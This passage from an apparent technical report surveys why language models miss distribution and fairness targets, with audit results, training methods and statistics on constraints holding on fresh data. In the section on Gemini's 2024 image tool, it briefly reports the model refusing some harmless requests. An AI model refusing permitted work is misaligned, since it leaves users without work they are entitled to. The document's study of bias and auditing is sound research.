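When Smith and colleagues asked for male and female characters with roughly equal probability, much of the imbalance in the stories remained. Simpler requests fail too. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. Swapping the two probabilities switched its usual answer to B, so the instruction affected only which answer the model repeated.

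In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) found that models nearly always answered "0" even when told to answer "1" 49% of the time. The researchers also tested a realistic genetics task, in which a fragment of genetic material matched genes A and B equally well, while 1,000 earlier fragments had matched only A and 1,500 only B. To keep the overall counts accurate, a model should assign such fragments to A 40% of the time. All five models worked this out in their reasoning but almost always chose B.

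Each call starts from the same prompt, with no record of other calls, so a model can't switch to B after answering A too often. To answer A 70% of the time across calls, it must have a 70% probability of answering A in each call, and training on single answers discourages that. Suppose a grader draws A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, then gives a point if the model's answer matches. A model that always answers A scores 0.70 on average, while one that answers A 70% of the time scores $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$.

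Jang and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions makes it worse at matching a target distribution. They measured total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. For example, a model that always answers A when the target is 70% A has a distance of 0.30. For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage of training, the average distance over five targets was 0.24 for the base model. It rose to 0.32 after imitation of good responses, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Rewards for single answers can't be the whole cause, since imitation alone increased the distance.

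Newer models miss the target by different amounts. With the 70/30 instruction, GPT-5.4 gave the more likely answer in 77% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it in all of them. Raising the sampling temperature helps little. On some targets, GPT-4o favoured its top answer so strongly that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

The failure can matter in practice. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to guard four computer servers by inspecting one per call, choosing each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one of the same two servers in 99.7% of 1,024 calls. An attacker who learned this pattern could target the least-inspected server and succeed 99.9% of the time, versus 75% against a guard who chose uniformly at random.

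Developers can supply the randomness. When Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could use it to choose evenly among ten digits. Letting a model run code also works, but only if the program starts from a fresh random seed, because in the researchers' setup, code without one gave the same result in every call.

For the lawyer stories, a developer could toss a coin before each request and add the lawyer's gender to the prompt. The model would then only have to meet a pointwise requirement. But the developer must know the options in advance and decide which requests get a coin toss.

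### Asking a model to be fair

Equal treatment of groups should be easier to achieve by instruction than a 70/30 split, because a model can give everyone the same advice without any randomness. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RupeeBias*, an audit of economic guidance for Indian technology workers. They wrote 39,150 prompts in English and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) about salaries, raises, job offers and freelance prices. Matched prompts differed in only one detail about a person, such as their caste, their religion or whether they live in a village.

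The researchers measured the gap between two answers as a percentage of their average. Salary estimates of 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees, for example, differ by 20%. Across nine models, the average gap between answers to matched prompts was 20.2%.

They then repeated the salary-estimate test with one sentence added to the instructions: "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." The gap narrowed for seven of the nine models in English and for eight in Hinglish. Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, improved the most, but its gap in English was still large, falling from 46.8% to 34.9%. The gap barely changed for DeepSeek V3.2 in English and widened for GLM 5.1 in both languages.

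The audit doesn't establish why the instruction backfired for GLM 5.1. One possibility is that "fair" is ambiguous. A model could take it to mean ignoring a person's caste or suggesting a higher salary to make up for discrimination, and the second would widen the measured gap. The model also answers each prompt without seeing its answers to the matching prompts, so it can't check that its answers agree.

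The measure counts erratic differences as well as consistent favouritism. Sarvam 105B was among the models whose favoured groups changed most from one prompt to the next, so some of its improvement may reflect steadier answers. Telling a model to ignore caste and religion when estimating a salary might work better, but Nair and colleagues tried only one wording.

### The Gemini images of 2024

A developer can also cause errors by applying an aim for a whole population to every request. In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini app's generation of images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Google explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account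 for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for a white veterinarian or for people in particular historical settings. Some of the images were inaccurate or offensive. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

Raghavan doesn't specify how Google did the tuning, but an instruction or a reward could cause the same error. Suppose users make 100 requests, each for a picture of one person. Eighty leave the person's gender open, and 20 call for a man, for example by asking for an eighteenth-century British admiral. The developer wants half of all the pictures to show women. Three models might respond as follows.

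| | Women in 80 open requests | Women in 20 requests for a man | Women overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies every picture | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| Makes up the difference in open requests | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Balances only open requests | 40 | 0 | 40% |

The first two models have the same overall share, although one of them gets ten pictures wrong. The third misses the overall target but does what most users would probably want. The developer should therefore set the target only for requests that leave gender open. A labeller can identify these one at a time, because each can be judged without looking at the others.

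### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose asking a model for a set of responses with a probability for each. For example, a user who wants a joke about coffee would ask for five jokes and their probabilities. The method requires no training.

The paper traces mode collapse partly to the people who label training data, who tend to prefer familiar text. The researchers examined 6,874 pairs of responses that labellers had rated equally correct. Labellers still tended to rate a response as more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. If the reward is the response's true quality $r(y)$ plus $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of this preference, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is

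$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r(y)/\beta} .$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good and the base model tells one four times as often as the other. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and training raises the odds to 16 to 1. When asked for a single joke, the model then mostly tells the familiar one. But a typical response to a request for five jokes contains five different jokes, so a model that always gives its most typical response can still provide variety when asked for a list.

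In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased a computed measure of diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one response at a time. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

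For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well helped more with poems and stories, but it may not help at all with simple questions that have many valid answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers within 100 attempts when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

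Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for several responses at once made each one somewhat worse, though less so for larger models. They also found that quality dropped further in very long lists.

### Rewarding a whole list

Developers can also train a model to write good lists. "Contains three different correct diagnoses" is a pointwise property of a list, so a fixed reward can encourage it. The best policy may write the same list every time, but this is acceptable because the list itself contains the variety. Set-level rewards for separate samples differ in that the model writes each output without seeing the others.

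Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, call their version multi-answer reinforcement learning. The model reasons about a question once and writes $K$ answers, $a_1$ to $a_K$. If $c_i$ is 1 when answer $a_i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the reward is the number of correct answers, $\sum_i c_i$. A separate reward for following the format discourages repeats. In a second version, the model also states a confidence $q_i$ in each answer, and the reward becomes

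$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2 .$$

This extends RLCR from one answer to several, and the best confidence in each answer is still the chance that it is correct.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per question on three tasks. In medical diagnosis, several conditions could fit a patient's symptoms, and in programming, different programs could solve the same problem. The third task, HotPotQA with relevant paragraphs removed, had one right answer to each question. The table covers the versions trained without stated confidences. For the model trained and prompted to give one answer, the researchers drew three separate responses.

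| Training | Prompt | Correct diagnoses per set | Accuracy of one diagnosis | Correct programs per set | Accuracy of one program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | One answer | 0.62 | 50% | 0.98 | 29% |
| One answer | Three answers | 0.67 | 42% | 0.95 | 35% |
| Three answers | Three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 1.35 | 49% |

Training a model to write lists helped more than asking it to. On HotPotQA, the trained model's lists contained the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 23% when the single-answer model wrote a list. Lists also took less computation, because the model reasoned once instead of three times. Three diagnoses took 677 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, compared with 1,191 for separate responses. But for a single diagnosis, the single-answer model was more accurate, at 50% compared with 42%.

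The count of different programs overstates variety because Puri and colleagues treat two programs as different if their code is structured differently. In one of their examples, three "different" programs check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of them convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate result they store. The third repeatedly divides by ten instead.

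Rewarding confidence worked well for diagnosis, where the calibration error of the first answer was 0.01, compared with 0.16 without that reward. On HotPotQA, the error was 0.31, worse than the 0.13 of a model trained with RLCR to give one answer. After training, the model still tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, even though the right answer was usually missing from the list and the reward favours a lower total in such cases.

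### Using a list to get one answer

A model that writes balanced lists can still give the same answer nearly every time when asked for only one. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 coin tosses in one response, heads and tails were almost exactly balanced. When they asked for a list of one toss, the result was 0.45 away from an even split, meaning one side came up about 95% of the time. The longer lists also alternated between heads and tails in nearly the same order each time, so a user who saw only the first item would not benefit from the list's balance.

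Picking an item at random from each list would vary the single answers, but they would match the target distribution only if the lists had the right proportions, which short lists may not. When Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers, each with a 15% chance of being "1", most models usually gave exactly one "1" per list. Independent draws would do that only about 35% of the time. A random pick from such a list gives "1" 10% of the time, not 15%.

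A program can avoid this rounding by using the stated probabilities as weights. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations of people deciding whether to donate to charity, the model proposed five replies at each turn, and a program picked one this way. The simulated donations were closer to those of real people than when the model wrote a single reply. This method requires generating five replies for each one used, and it works only if the stated probabilities suit the purpose.

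The probabilities a model states can differ from how often it gives each answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list American states with a probability for each, its figures, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. But when the model was asked directly for one state, its answers were mostly a few states, such as California and Texas. For their main test of open-ended questions, the researchers therefore counted the models' answers instead of relying on stated probabilities.

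A model's description of a distribution can still be useful for learning about a population. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with Pew Research Center surveys of Americans on 100 questions. When the model played 100 different people, one per call, its answers were off from the real distribution of opinions by 0.46 on average. When they asked it once to estimate the distribution, its estimate was off by 0.22. But an auditor who wants to know what users receive has to count outputs, because GPT-4o would correctly describe its 70/30 instruction if asked and still give users A every time.

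## What can an overseer label instead of a single output?

An overseer can label a group of cases with a known count, a pair of answers to almost identical prompts, or a set of answers to the same prompt. Such labels can describe properties that no single output has. But each kind of label omits some information, and the training loss may discard more.

### A known count for a group

Suppose a hospital knows that three of the ten patients on a ward have an infection, but not which three. Learning from label proportions uses groups like this one, called bags, to train a classifier for individual cases when the developer knows only the share of each label in each bag. Elections produce such data because individual votes are secret but regional results are public.

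The simplest loss compares the known share with the classifier's average prediction. If $\bar f$ is the average probability of infection that the classifier gives to the ten patients, the loss is

$$-0.3\ln\bar f-0.7\ln(1-\bar f).$$

This is the logarithmic score applied to the average, and it is lowest when $\bar f$ is 0.3. If the average is 0.5, the loss pushes all ten probabilities down equally, because the count doesn't distinguish one patient from another. The loss is at its minimum for a classifier that gives every patient 30%, for one that gives the right three patients 100% and the rest 0%, and for one that gives three wrong patients 100% and the rest 0%.

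A few labelled cases can help distinguish between classifiers that predict the same class shares. Mann and McCallum (2007), in *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization*, fit a classifier to a small labelled set and penalize the KL divergence between the expected class shares and the classifier's average predictions on a large unlabelled set. On a protein structure task, the classifier reached 57.1% accuracy with two labelled examples and the correct shares. Without the shares, it reached 52.4% with two examples and 56.7% with a hundred.

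The label shares an overseer provides don't have to be exact. In a test of recognising names in text, the most common label made up 84% of cases, but accuracy fell only slightly when Mann and McCallum gave the program a figure of 61%. The method sometimes gave every case the same probabilities, so they adjusted how peaked the predictions were to prevent this.

*Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) describes a training method that alternates between two steps. The first step finds the distribution over labels that meets the required count and is nearest to the model's current predictions in KL divergence. The second fits the model to that distribution. As with the biographies of women, the nearest distribution is an exponential tilt, with one multiplier for each constraint.

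For example, suppose the model gives four patients on the ward an 80% chance of infection and the other six a 30% chance, which adds up to five expected infections. To bring the total down to three, the tilt multiplies every patient's odds by about a third. The first four drop to 57% and the other six to 12%. The count therefore changes how many infections the model predicts but not how it ranks the patients, even if that ranking is wrong.

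### Learning from many groups

Several bags can show which cases are positive even without labelled examples, provided that the bags differ. Suppose the classifier uses only whether a patient has a fever, giving probability $u$ to patients with one and $v$ to the rest. On the first ward three patients have a fever and three are infected. On a second ward of ten, eight have a fever and eight are infected. Matching both counts requires

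$$3u+7v=3, \qquad 8u+2v=8,$$

and the only solution is $u=1$ and $v=0$. If both wards had three patients with a fever and three infections, the two equations would be the same, and a probability of 30% for everyone would still fit.

Large bags filled at random have much the same makeup, so they provide less information about single cases than small ones do. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, show how quickly accuracy falls as bags grow. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using either random bags or bags of similar images.

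| Images per bag | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bags, matching averages | 93.5% | 90.1% | 75.2% | 60.0% |
| Random bags, Ma and colleagues' method | 94.0% | 92.0% | 84.1% | 66.7% |
| Bags of similar images, matching averages | 93.3% | 91.3% | 86.3% | 72.9% |
| Bags of similar images, Ma and colleagues' method | 94.0% | 92.3% | 89.1% | 75.2% |

These are the best accuracies on the test images, so they somewhat overstate performance. With 100 classes and random bags of 128, the new method's accuracy was only 24%.

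The new method matches the average and also the makeup of pairs and larger combinations of cases. On the ward with three infections, 6 of the 90 ordered pairs of patients consist of two infected people, or 6.7%. A classifier that gives every patient a 30% chance of infection predicts 9%, while one that is certain that three particular patients are infected and the rest are not predicts 6.7%. If every patient really had a 30% chance, the number of infections would vary from ward to ward, and the share of infected pairs would average 9%. The variation between wards therefore provides information that the average doesn't. But a classifier that is certain about the wrong three patients on this ward still predicts the right share of pairs.

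Ma and colleagues also trained on photographs of blood cells, treating each patient's cells as one bag. Accuracy was 93.9%, but a score that weights all 13 cell types equally was 69.8%, so the classifier was much worse on some of the rarer types.

Their theory assumes that each case's label depends only on that case's features. If the second ward had a contaminated water supply, its infections might have nothing to do with fever, but the classifier would still learn to treat fever as a sign of infection, and no one could detect the mistake from the counts.

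### Matching counts across a collection of predictions

Developers can also require a label to appear a certain number of times across a model's predictions. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied labelled photographs in which men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images. A model trained on these photographs labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of new cooking images. A model can exaggerate an imbalance even if every training label is right, because guessing the more common gender improves its accuracy when a picture is unclear.

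Zhao and colleagues required the share of men predicted for each activity to be within five percentage points of the share in the training data. Their program labels all the images, counts the men and women in each activity, raises a Lagrange multiplier for each limit that the predictions break, and labels the images again. It repeats this for up to 100 rounds without retraining the model. The method needs a large batch of images at once because a gender ratio can't be measured from a single image.

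The correction raised men's share of the cooks to 20%, still well below the permitted minimum of 28%. It reduced the average exaggeration across 212 activities by 40.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. On a second task, recognising objects in photographs with people, it reduced the exaggeration by 47.5%.

The program could reach the target ratio by relabelling some women as men, so a corrected ratio doesn't show that the right images changed. The target also matched the imbalance in the training data, so a model that identified two thirds of cooks as women would pass.

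### Changing one detail in the prompt

In a matched-pair audit, the auditor sends a model two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a name, and compares the answers. *RupeeBias* audited salary advice this way. The auditor judges only whether the two answers differ in a way that matters. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it means that two equally bad answers pass.

A difference within one pair is weak evidence of favouritism, since small changes in wording often change an answer. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models to explain identical decisions about people whose names or other demographic details differed. Across 400 pairs, the average absolute difference in length between the two explanations was 30 words, but this average would be above zero even if the models favoured nobody. If the first explanation is 30 words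 longer in half the pairs and 30 words shorter in the other half, the average absolute difference is 30 and the average signed difference is zero. Veldanda also reports signed differences by group, which are better evidence of who is at a disadvantage. Swapping two names from the same group would give a useful baseline.

Training on pairs has the same problem. A loss that squares the difference between the two answers' scores penalises variety even when the groups get equal treatment on average. The remedy for target shares also works here. The developer can draw two answers to each prompt, form two pairs with one answer to each prompt, and multiply the score gap in the first pair by the score gap in the second.

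In a 2024 study, OpenAI compared ChatGPT's responses across names, using a language model to help evaluate them. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) reports that the quality of GPT-4o mini's responses did not differ significantly between names associated with different genders or races. The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 1% for every model except the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. At such rates, a reviewer would typically have to check more than a hundred cases to find one example. All these models are now well out of date.

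### Changing the political side

Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025. The test contains 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other that it weakens healthcare. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic wants Claude to treat opposing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis".

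Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports that Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 95% for even-handedness, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. A model that refused both requests in every pair would treat the two sides equally but would not be useful. The test also measures how often a model refuses and how well it presents opposing perspectives.

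Using a company's own model to grade its competitors creates a conflict of interest, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how even-handedness is defined. Anthropic acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition or measure, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

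Unlike the pair score, the training reward Anthropic describes applies to single responses. It encourages certain traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A per-case reward can encourage this trait because a single response can show it, but the trait doesn't guarantee equal effort. A model could write three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other without revealing its politics in either answer, and only a comparison would show the difference. In 2026, before the American midterm elections, Anthropic again described trait rewards, reinforced by standing instructions about neutrality in every Claude.ai conversation.

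### Guessing the group from the reply

Comparing matched pairs requires a score, and an auditor may not know in advance which difference to look for. Wang, Clark and Peña instead trained classifiers to predict a library patron's sex or ethnicity from a model's reply. If the replies are the same for every group, the classifiers should do no better than chance.

The researchers wrote emails to imaginary librarians asking for help with research, uploading a résumé or recovering a password, and varied the senders' names. Three open models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, each generated 2,500 replies for university libraries and 2,500 for public libraries. The researchers trained classifiers on four fifths of the replies, using how often each reply contained the 50 most frequent content words, and tested them on the rest.

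For ethnicity, none of the 18 tests found a significant difference from chance. For sex, only Llama-3.1's replies from university libraries gave a significant result, and the best classifier was right 55.8% of the time. The main clue was that Llama opened with "Dear" and the patron's name in 66.1% of its replies to women and 48.4% of its replies to men.

A classifier can miss some of the difference between two groups' replies. When the groups are the same size, the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance between their replies. Guessing "woman" whenever a reply opened with "Dear" and the patron's name would have been right about 59% of the time, more often than the trained classifiers. A result near chance therefore shows only that a particular classifier found no difference in the features it received.

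These features were also narrow, since replies can use the same words equally often and still differ in accuracy or in the quality of the sources they recommend. Earlier audits of human librarians judged completeness and courtesy, and some found worse service for patrons with African American or Arab-sounding names. The library audit's finding is reassuring about vocabulary, but it isn't evidence that the models serve patrons better than librarians do.

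A developer could use the classifier to reward the model more for replies that the classifier can't classify. The developer would need to retrain the classifier regularly, since the model might stop using "Dear" but differ in some other way.

### Comparing sets of answers

An overseer can also look at two sets of answers to the same prompt and choose the better set. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, adapt a common training method to such choices. The original method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of single answers without a separate reward model. It gives each answer an implied score,

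$$s(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is higher the more training has raised the answer's probability. The multi-sample version, mDPO, compares the average score of a preferred set $y_1^+,\dots,y_k^+$ with that of a rejected set $y_1^-,\dots,y_k^-$:

$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k s(y_i^+)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k s(y_i^-)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability. A related method, mIPO, trains the difference towards a fixed size instead of always rewarding a larger difference.

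Averaging loses part of what the overseer expressed. An overseer may prefer a set with one woman lawyer and one man lawyer to both a set of two women and a set of two men. As with average rewards, averaging scores based on the lawyer's gender cannot rank the mixed set above both of the others.

Training can still move a skewed model towards balance. When the rejected sets are mostly about men, the comparisons raise the probability of stories about women. But these fixed comparisons don't reverse that push once more than half the stories are about women. The final share depends on the settings, the length of training and any other terms in the loss.

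In the first experiment, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters learned to pick random integers from a range. The preferred sets were evenly spread and the rejected ones were not. On 100 test prompts, the mDPO model's distribution was more even than the DPO model's 80% of the time, and the mIPO model's was more even than its single-answer equivalent's 95% of the time. All the methods also had a term for imitating the preferred answers, which itself pushes the model towards their proportions. Without it, the models tended to pick numbers outside the range.

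In the second experiment, the researchers trained an image generator on pictures of people in 40 occupations and tested it on ten others. Each preferred set had six images, one for every combination of two genders and three races, and the rejected images came from the original generator. They measured diversity as one minus the collision probability.

| | Gender diversity | Race diversity |
|---|---|---|
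| Original generator | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Supervised training | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO, single images | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO, sets of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |
| Perfectly even split | 0.500 | 0.667 |

Comparing sets gave the best result, but supervised training alone achieved about 85% of the improvement. An index of 0.353 corresponds to a gender split of roughly 77 to 23, so much of the imbalance remained.

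In the third experiment, the preferred stories came from a newer model instructed to use five different genres, and the rejected ones came from an older model without those instructions. Models trained to compare sets of stories wrote in a wider mix of genres than models trained to compare single stories. The KL divergence from an even mix (lower is more even) was 0.142 for mDPO with sets of five and 0.170 for DPO. It was 0.050 for mIPO and 0.125 for the single-answer version. GPT-4o also rated the quality of the stories slightly higher.

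### Can people judge a set?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues assembled most of the preferred sets by rule, without asking people to choose between sets. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn from good labels on sets, but they don't show that people can supply those labels.

Chance makes the task difficult even for someone who counts perfectly. Suppose an overseer compares four stories from a balanced model with four from a model that writes about women 20% of the time, and picks the more even set. The balanced model wins 52% of the comparisons, ties 33%, and loses 15%. A person reading long stories would also have to remember them all and decide how to weigh better balance against a worse story.

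Comparing sets can also help when single labels are unreliable. Suppose one model's answers are better on average, but a single answer from it beats one from another model only 60% of the time. If quality follows a bell curve, the average of five answers from the better model will be higher than the other model's about 71% of the time. In a test of general quality, Wang, Zhao and colleagues labelled every answer from a larger model as better than every answer from a smaller one, and training on sets helped. When GPT-4o compared the answers directly, which gave cleaner labels, sets had no clear advantage over single answers.

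*Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that drawing more accepted and rejected answers for each prompt reduces the trained model's accidental biases in features such as length. Using sets this way helps reduce noise, but it doesn't let an overseer choose a new target share.

For a known attribute such as gender, it is probably better to ask people whether each lawyer is a woman and have a program count the women. For diversity, people can judge whether two answers differ in a way that matters. Li and colleagues trained their Darling classifier on such judgements, and a program can then combine them over a larger set of answers.

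### When group labels are wrong or missing

Mistakes about group membership usually make a gap look smaller. If two groups are the same size and an auditor randomly assigns a share $e$ of each group to the other, the measured gap is $1-2e$ times the real one. With 10% of people in the wrong group, a 20-point gap looks like 16 points.

Names are an uncertain guide to group membership. In the library audit, first names varied by sex but not by ethnicity, so only surnames indicated ethnicity. Few surnames indicate that someone is of two or more races, which was one of the six groups. The classifiers could therefore have failed to recover all six labels even if a model treated patrons differently by surname. The gender labels in Zhao and colleagues' photographs had other weaknesses. They recorded only two genders, as annotators perceived them, and in one dataset the researchers inferred the labels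 from captions that mentioned a man or a woman.

When group membership is private, a lender may know only the makeup of each district. Suppose group A makes up 30% of applicants in one district, where the lender approves 44% of all applicants, and 80% in another, where it approves 34%. If each group has the same approval rate in both districts, the method used for the wards gives approval rates of 30% for group A and 50% for group B. But the same figures would appear if the lender treated both groups alike within each district and was stricter in the second. Only records that link decisions to group membership could distinguish these two explanations, and even a small sample of volunteers would help.

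Matched prompts avoid the need for such records because the auditor supplies the detail that signals the group. But they measure only the response to that signal, not to everything else that distinguishes real users. Wang, Clark and Peña cite earlier work in which language models, including GPT-4, described African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race but produced strongly negative stereotypes about people who wrote in African American English. Their own emails were all in standard English, so their audit could not detect this kind of bias.

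## Does a property achieved in training hold on fresh data of the same kind?

A property achieved in training usually holds approximately on fresh data from the same source. When a constraint met on the training data is also met on such fresh data, this is called constraint generalisation. For example, a lender may train a model to keep two groups' approval rates within five points of each other. It has checked this only on past applicants, but it wants the limit to hold for future ones. Small breaches are normal. Large ones mostly occur when a group has few cases or the model is flexible enough to memorise its training data.

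### A limit met exactly

Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 randomly drawn applicants from each group, with approval rates near one half. Training stops at a gap of exactly five points, because narrowing it further would reduce accuracy. The gap among all future applicants will differ by chance and is as likely to be wider as narrower, so it exceeds the five-point limit about half the time. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove this for large samples, even for simple models that don't overfit.

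The typical size of the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}}\approx 0.022 ,$$

or 2.2 percentage points, so the true gap typically lies somewhere between 2.8 and 7.2 points. An auditor who checks the model on another 1,000 people per group adds a second chance error of the same size. The auditor will also see a breach about half the time.

A flexible model makes this worse. Many versions of it may be almost equally accurate, and training can settle on one whose gap happens to be small for these applicants. The errors then no longer balance out, and the true gap is usually wider than the measured one.

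### How many cases does a check need?

An auditor who wants to detect a five-point gap between two rates near one half, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real gap, needs

$$n = \frac{2\times 0.25\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

cases in each group. A two-point gap takes about 9,800, because the number grows with the inverse square of the gap.

The more constraints there are, the less likely they are all to hold on fresh data. If sixteen independent constraints each hold with 95% probability, all of them hold only 44% of the time, since $0.95^{16}\approx 0.44$. If training leaves each one exactly on its limit, so that each has about a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all sixteen hold is about one in 65,536. For a 95% chance that all sixteen hold, each needs a chance of about 99.7%. Real constraints are seldom independent. For example, a model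 that becomes more lenient approves more people in every group, so minimum approval rates tend to hold or fail together.

### Test results for rate constraints

When Cotter and colleagues tested rate constraints in 2018, they measured how far the worst constraint exceeded its limit, both in training and on separate test data. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for the mixtures of models they trained using the true rates to set the multipliers. It omits one task that had no separate test data for its constraint.

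| Task | Training examples | No constraint, test | Constrained, training | Constrained, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 31,647 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| High income (Adult) | 34,189 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 4,320 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Matching business records | 11,560 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Recognising map searches | 420,000 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Filtering search results | 1,282,532 | 32.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

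The constraints helped on five of the six tasks, but every mixture exceeded its limit on the test data. This is unsurprising, because each task had at least four constraints and the table reports the worst. Even if each constraint had a 50% chance of holding, at least one would usually fail.

The failure on the Adult data came from a constraint that the model recognise people who actually earned more than $50,000 in each of four groups at least 95% as often as it recognised such people overall. The training data contained only 345 Black high earners, and the test data 179. With 179 people, chance alone typically moves a rate near one half by 3.7 percentage points. The best single model from the same training run violated the constraint by only 1.5 points, so chance may explain part of the mixture's failure.

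The business task was to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same business. The model had to find at least 95% of the true matches in each of sixteen countries, some of which had very little data. The test set contained 3,856 pairs, or at most 241 per country on average. Across all eight models and mixtures that used the true rates, the largest shortfall from the 95% target in any country ranged from 0 to 9.5 points in training and from 7.5 to 19 points on the test data.

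On this task, models trained with a smooth proxy throughout breached the constraint by at most 4.2 points on test data. But they got 25–34% of the test pairs wrong, compared with 17–21% for the models that used the true rates. The proxy was stricter than the real constraint, so it created an unintended safety margin but reduced accuracy.

### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

A large neural network can fit its training data so well that almost no gap between groups is left to penalise. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays. Before they added any fairness penalty, the average difference in AUROC (the chance that an image showing a condition scores higher than one without it) between men and women was 0.002 on the training images and 0.047 on the test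 images.

They then tried several penalties, computed on either the training images or a held-out set. The table shows the average difference in AUROC on the test images.

| Penalty | Computed on training images | Computed on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | – |
| Difference in average loss | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| Difference in error rates | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| Difference in positive predictions | 0.076 | 0.054 |

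Only one penalty narrowed the difference in AUROC, and for the condition where it helped most, it widened differences between age groups. Computing the penalty on held-out images didn't solve the problem, because the network trained on the penalty and could overfit those images too. The penalties were also poor proxies for the difference in AUROC, which rose slightly even on the held-out images.

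These X-ray results are weak evidence about any particular penalty because the test set had only 234 images. If 15 of 105 women had a condition, chance alone would typically move the AUROC for women by about 0.07, which is more than most of the differences in the table.

The researchers' test on face recognition was larger, with 9,177 test images of 1,000 people. The network recognised men more accurately than women, so they changed the training to demand a clearer separation between women's faces. On new photographs of people in the training data, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. But it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of people the network had never seen, and a face recognition system has to work on such people.

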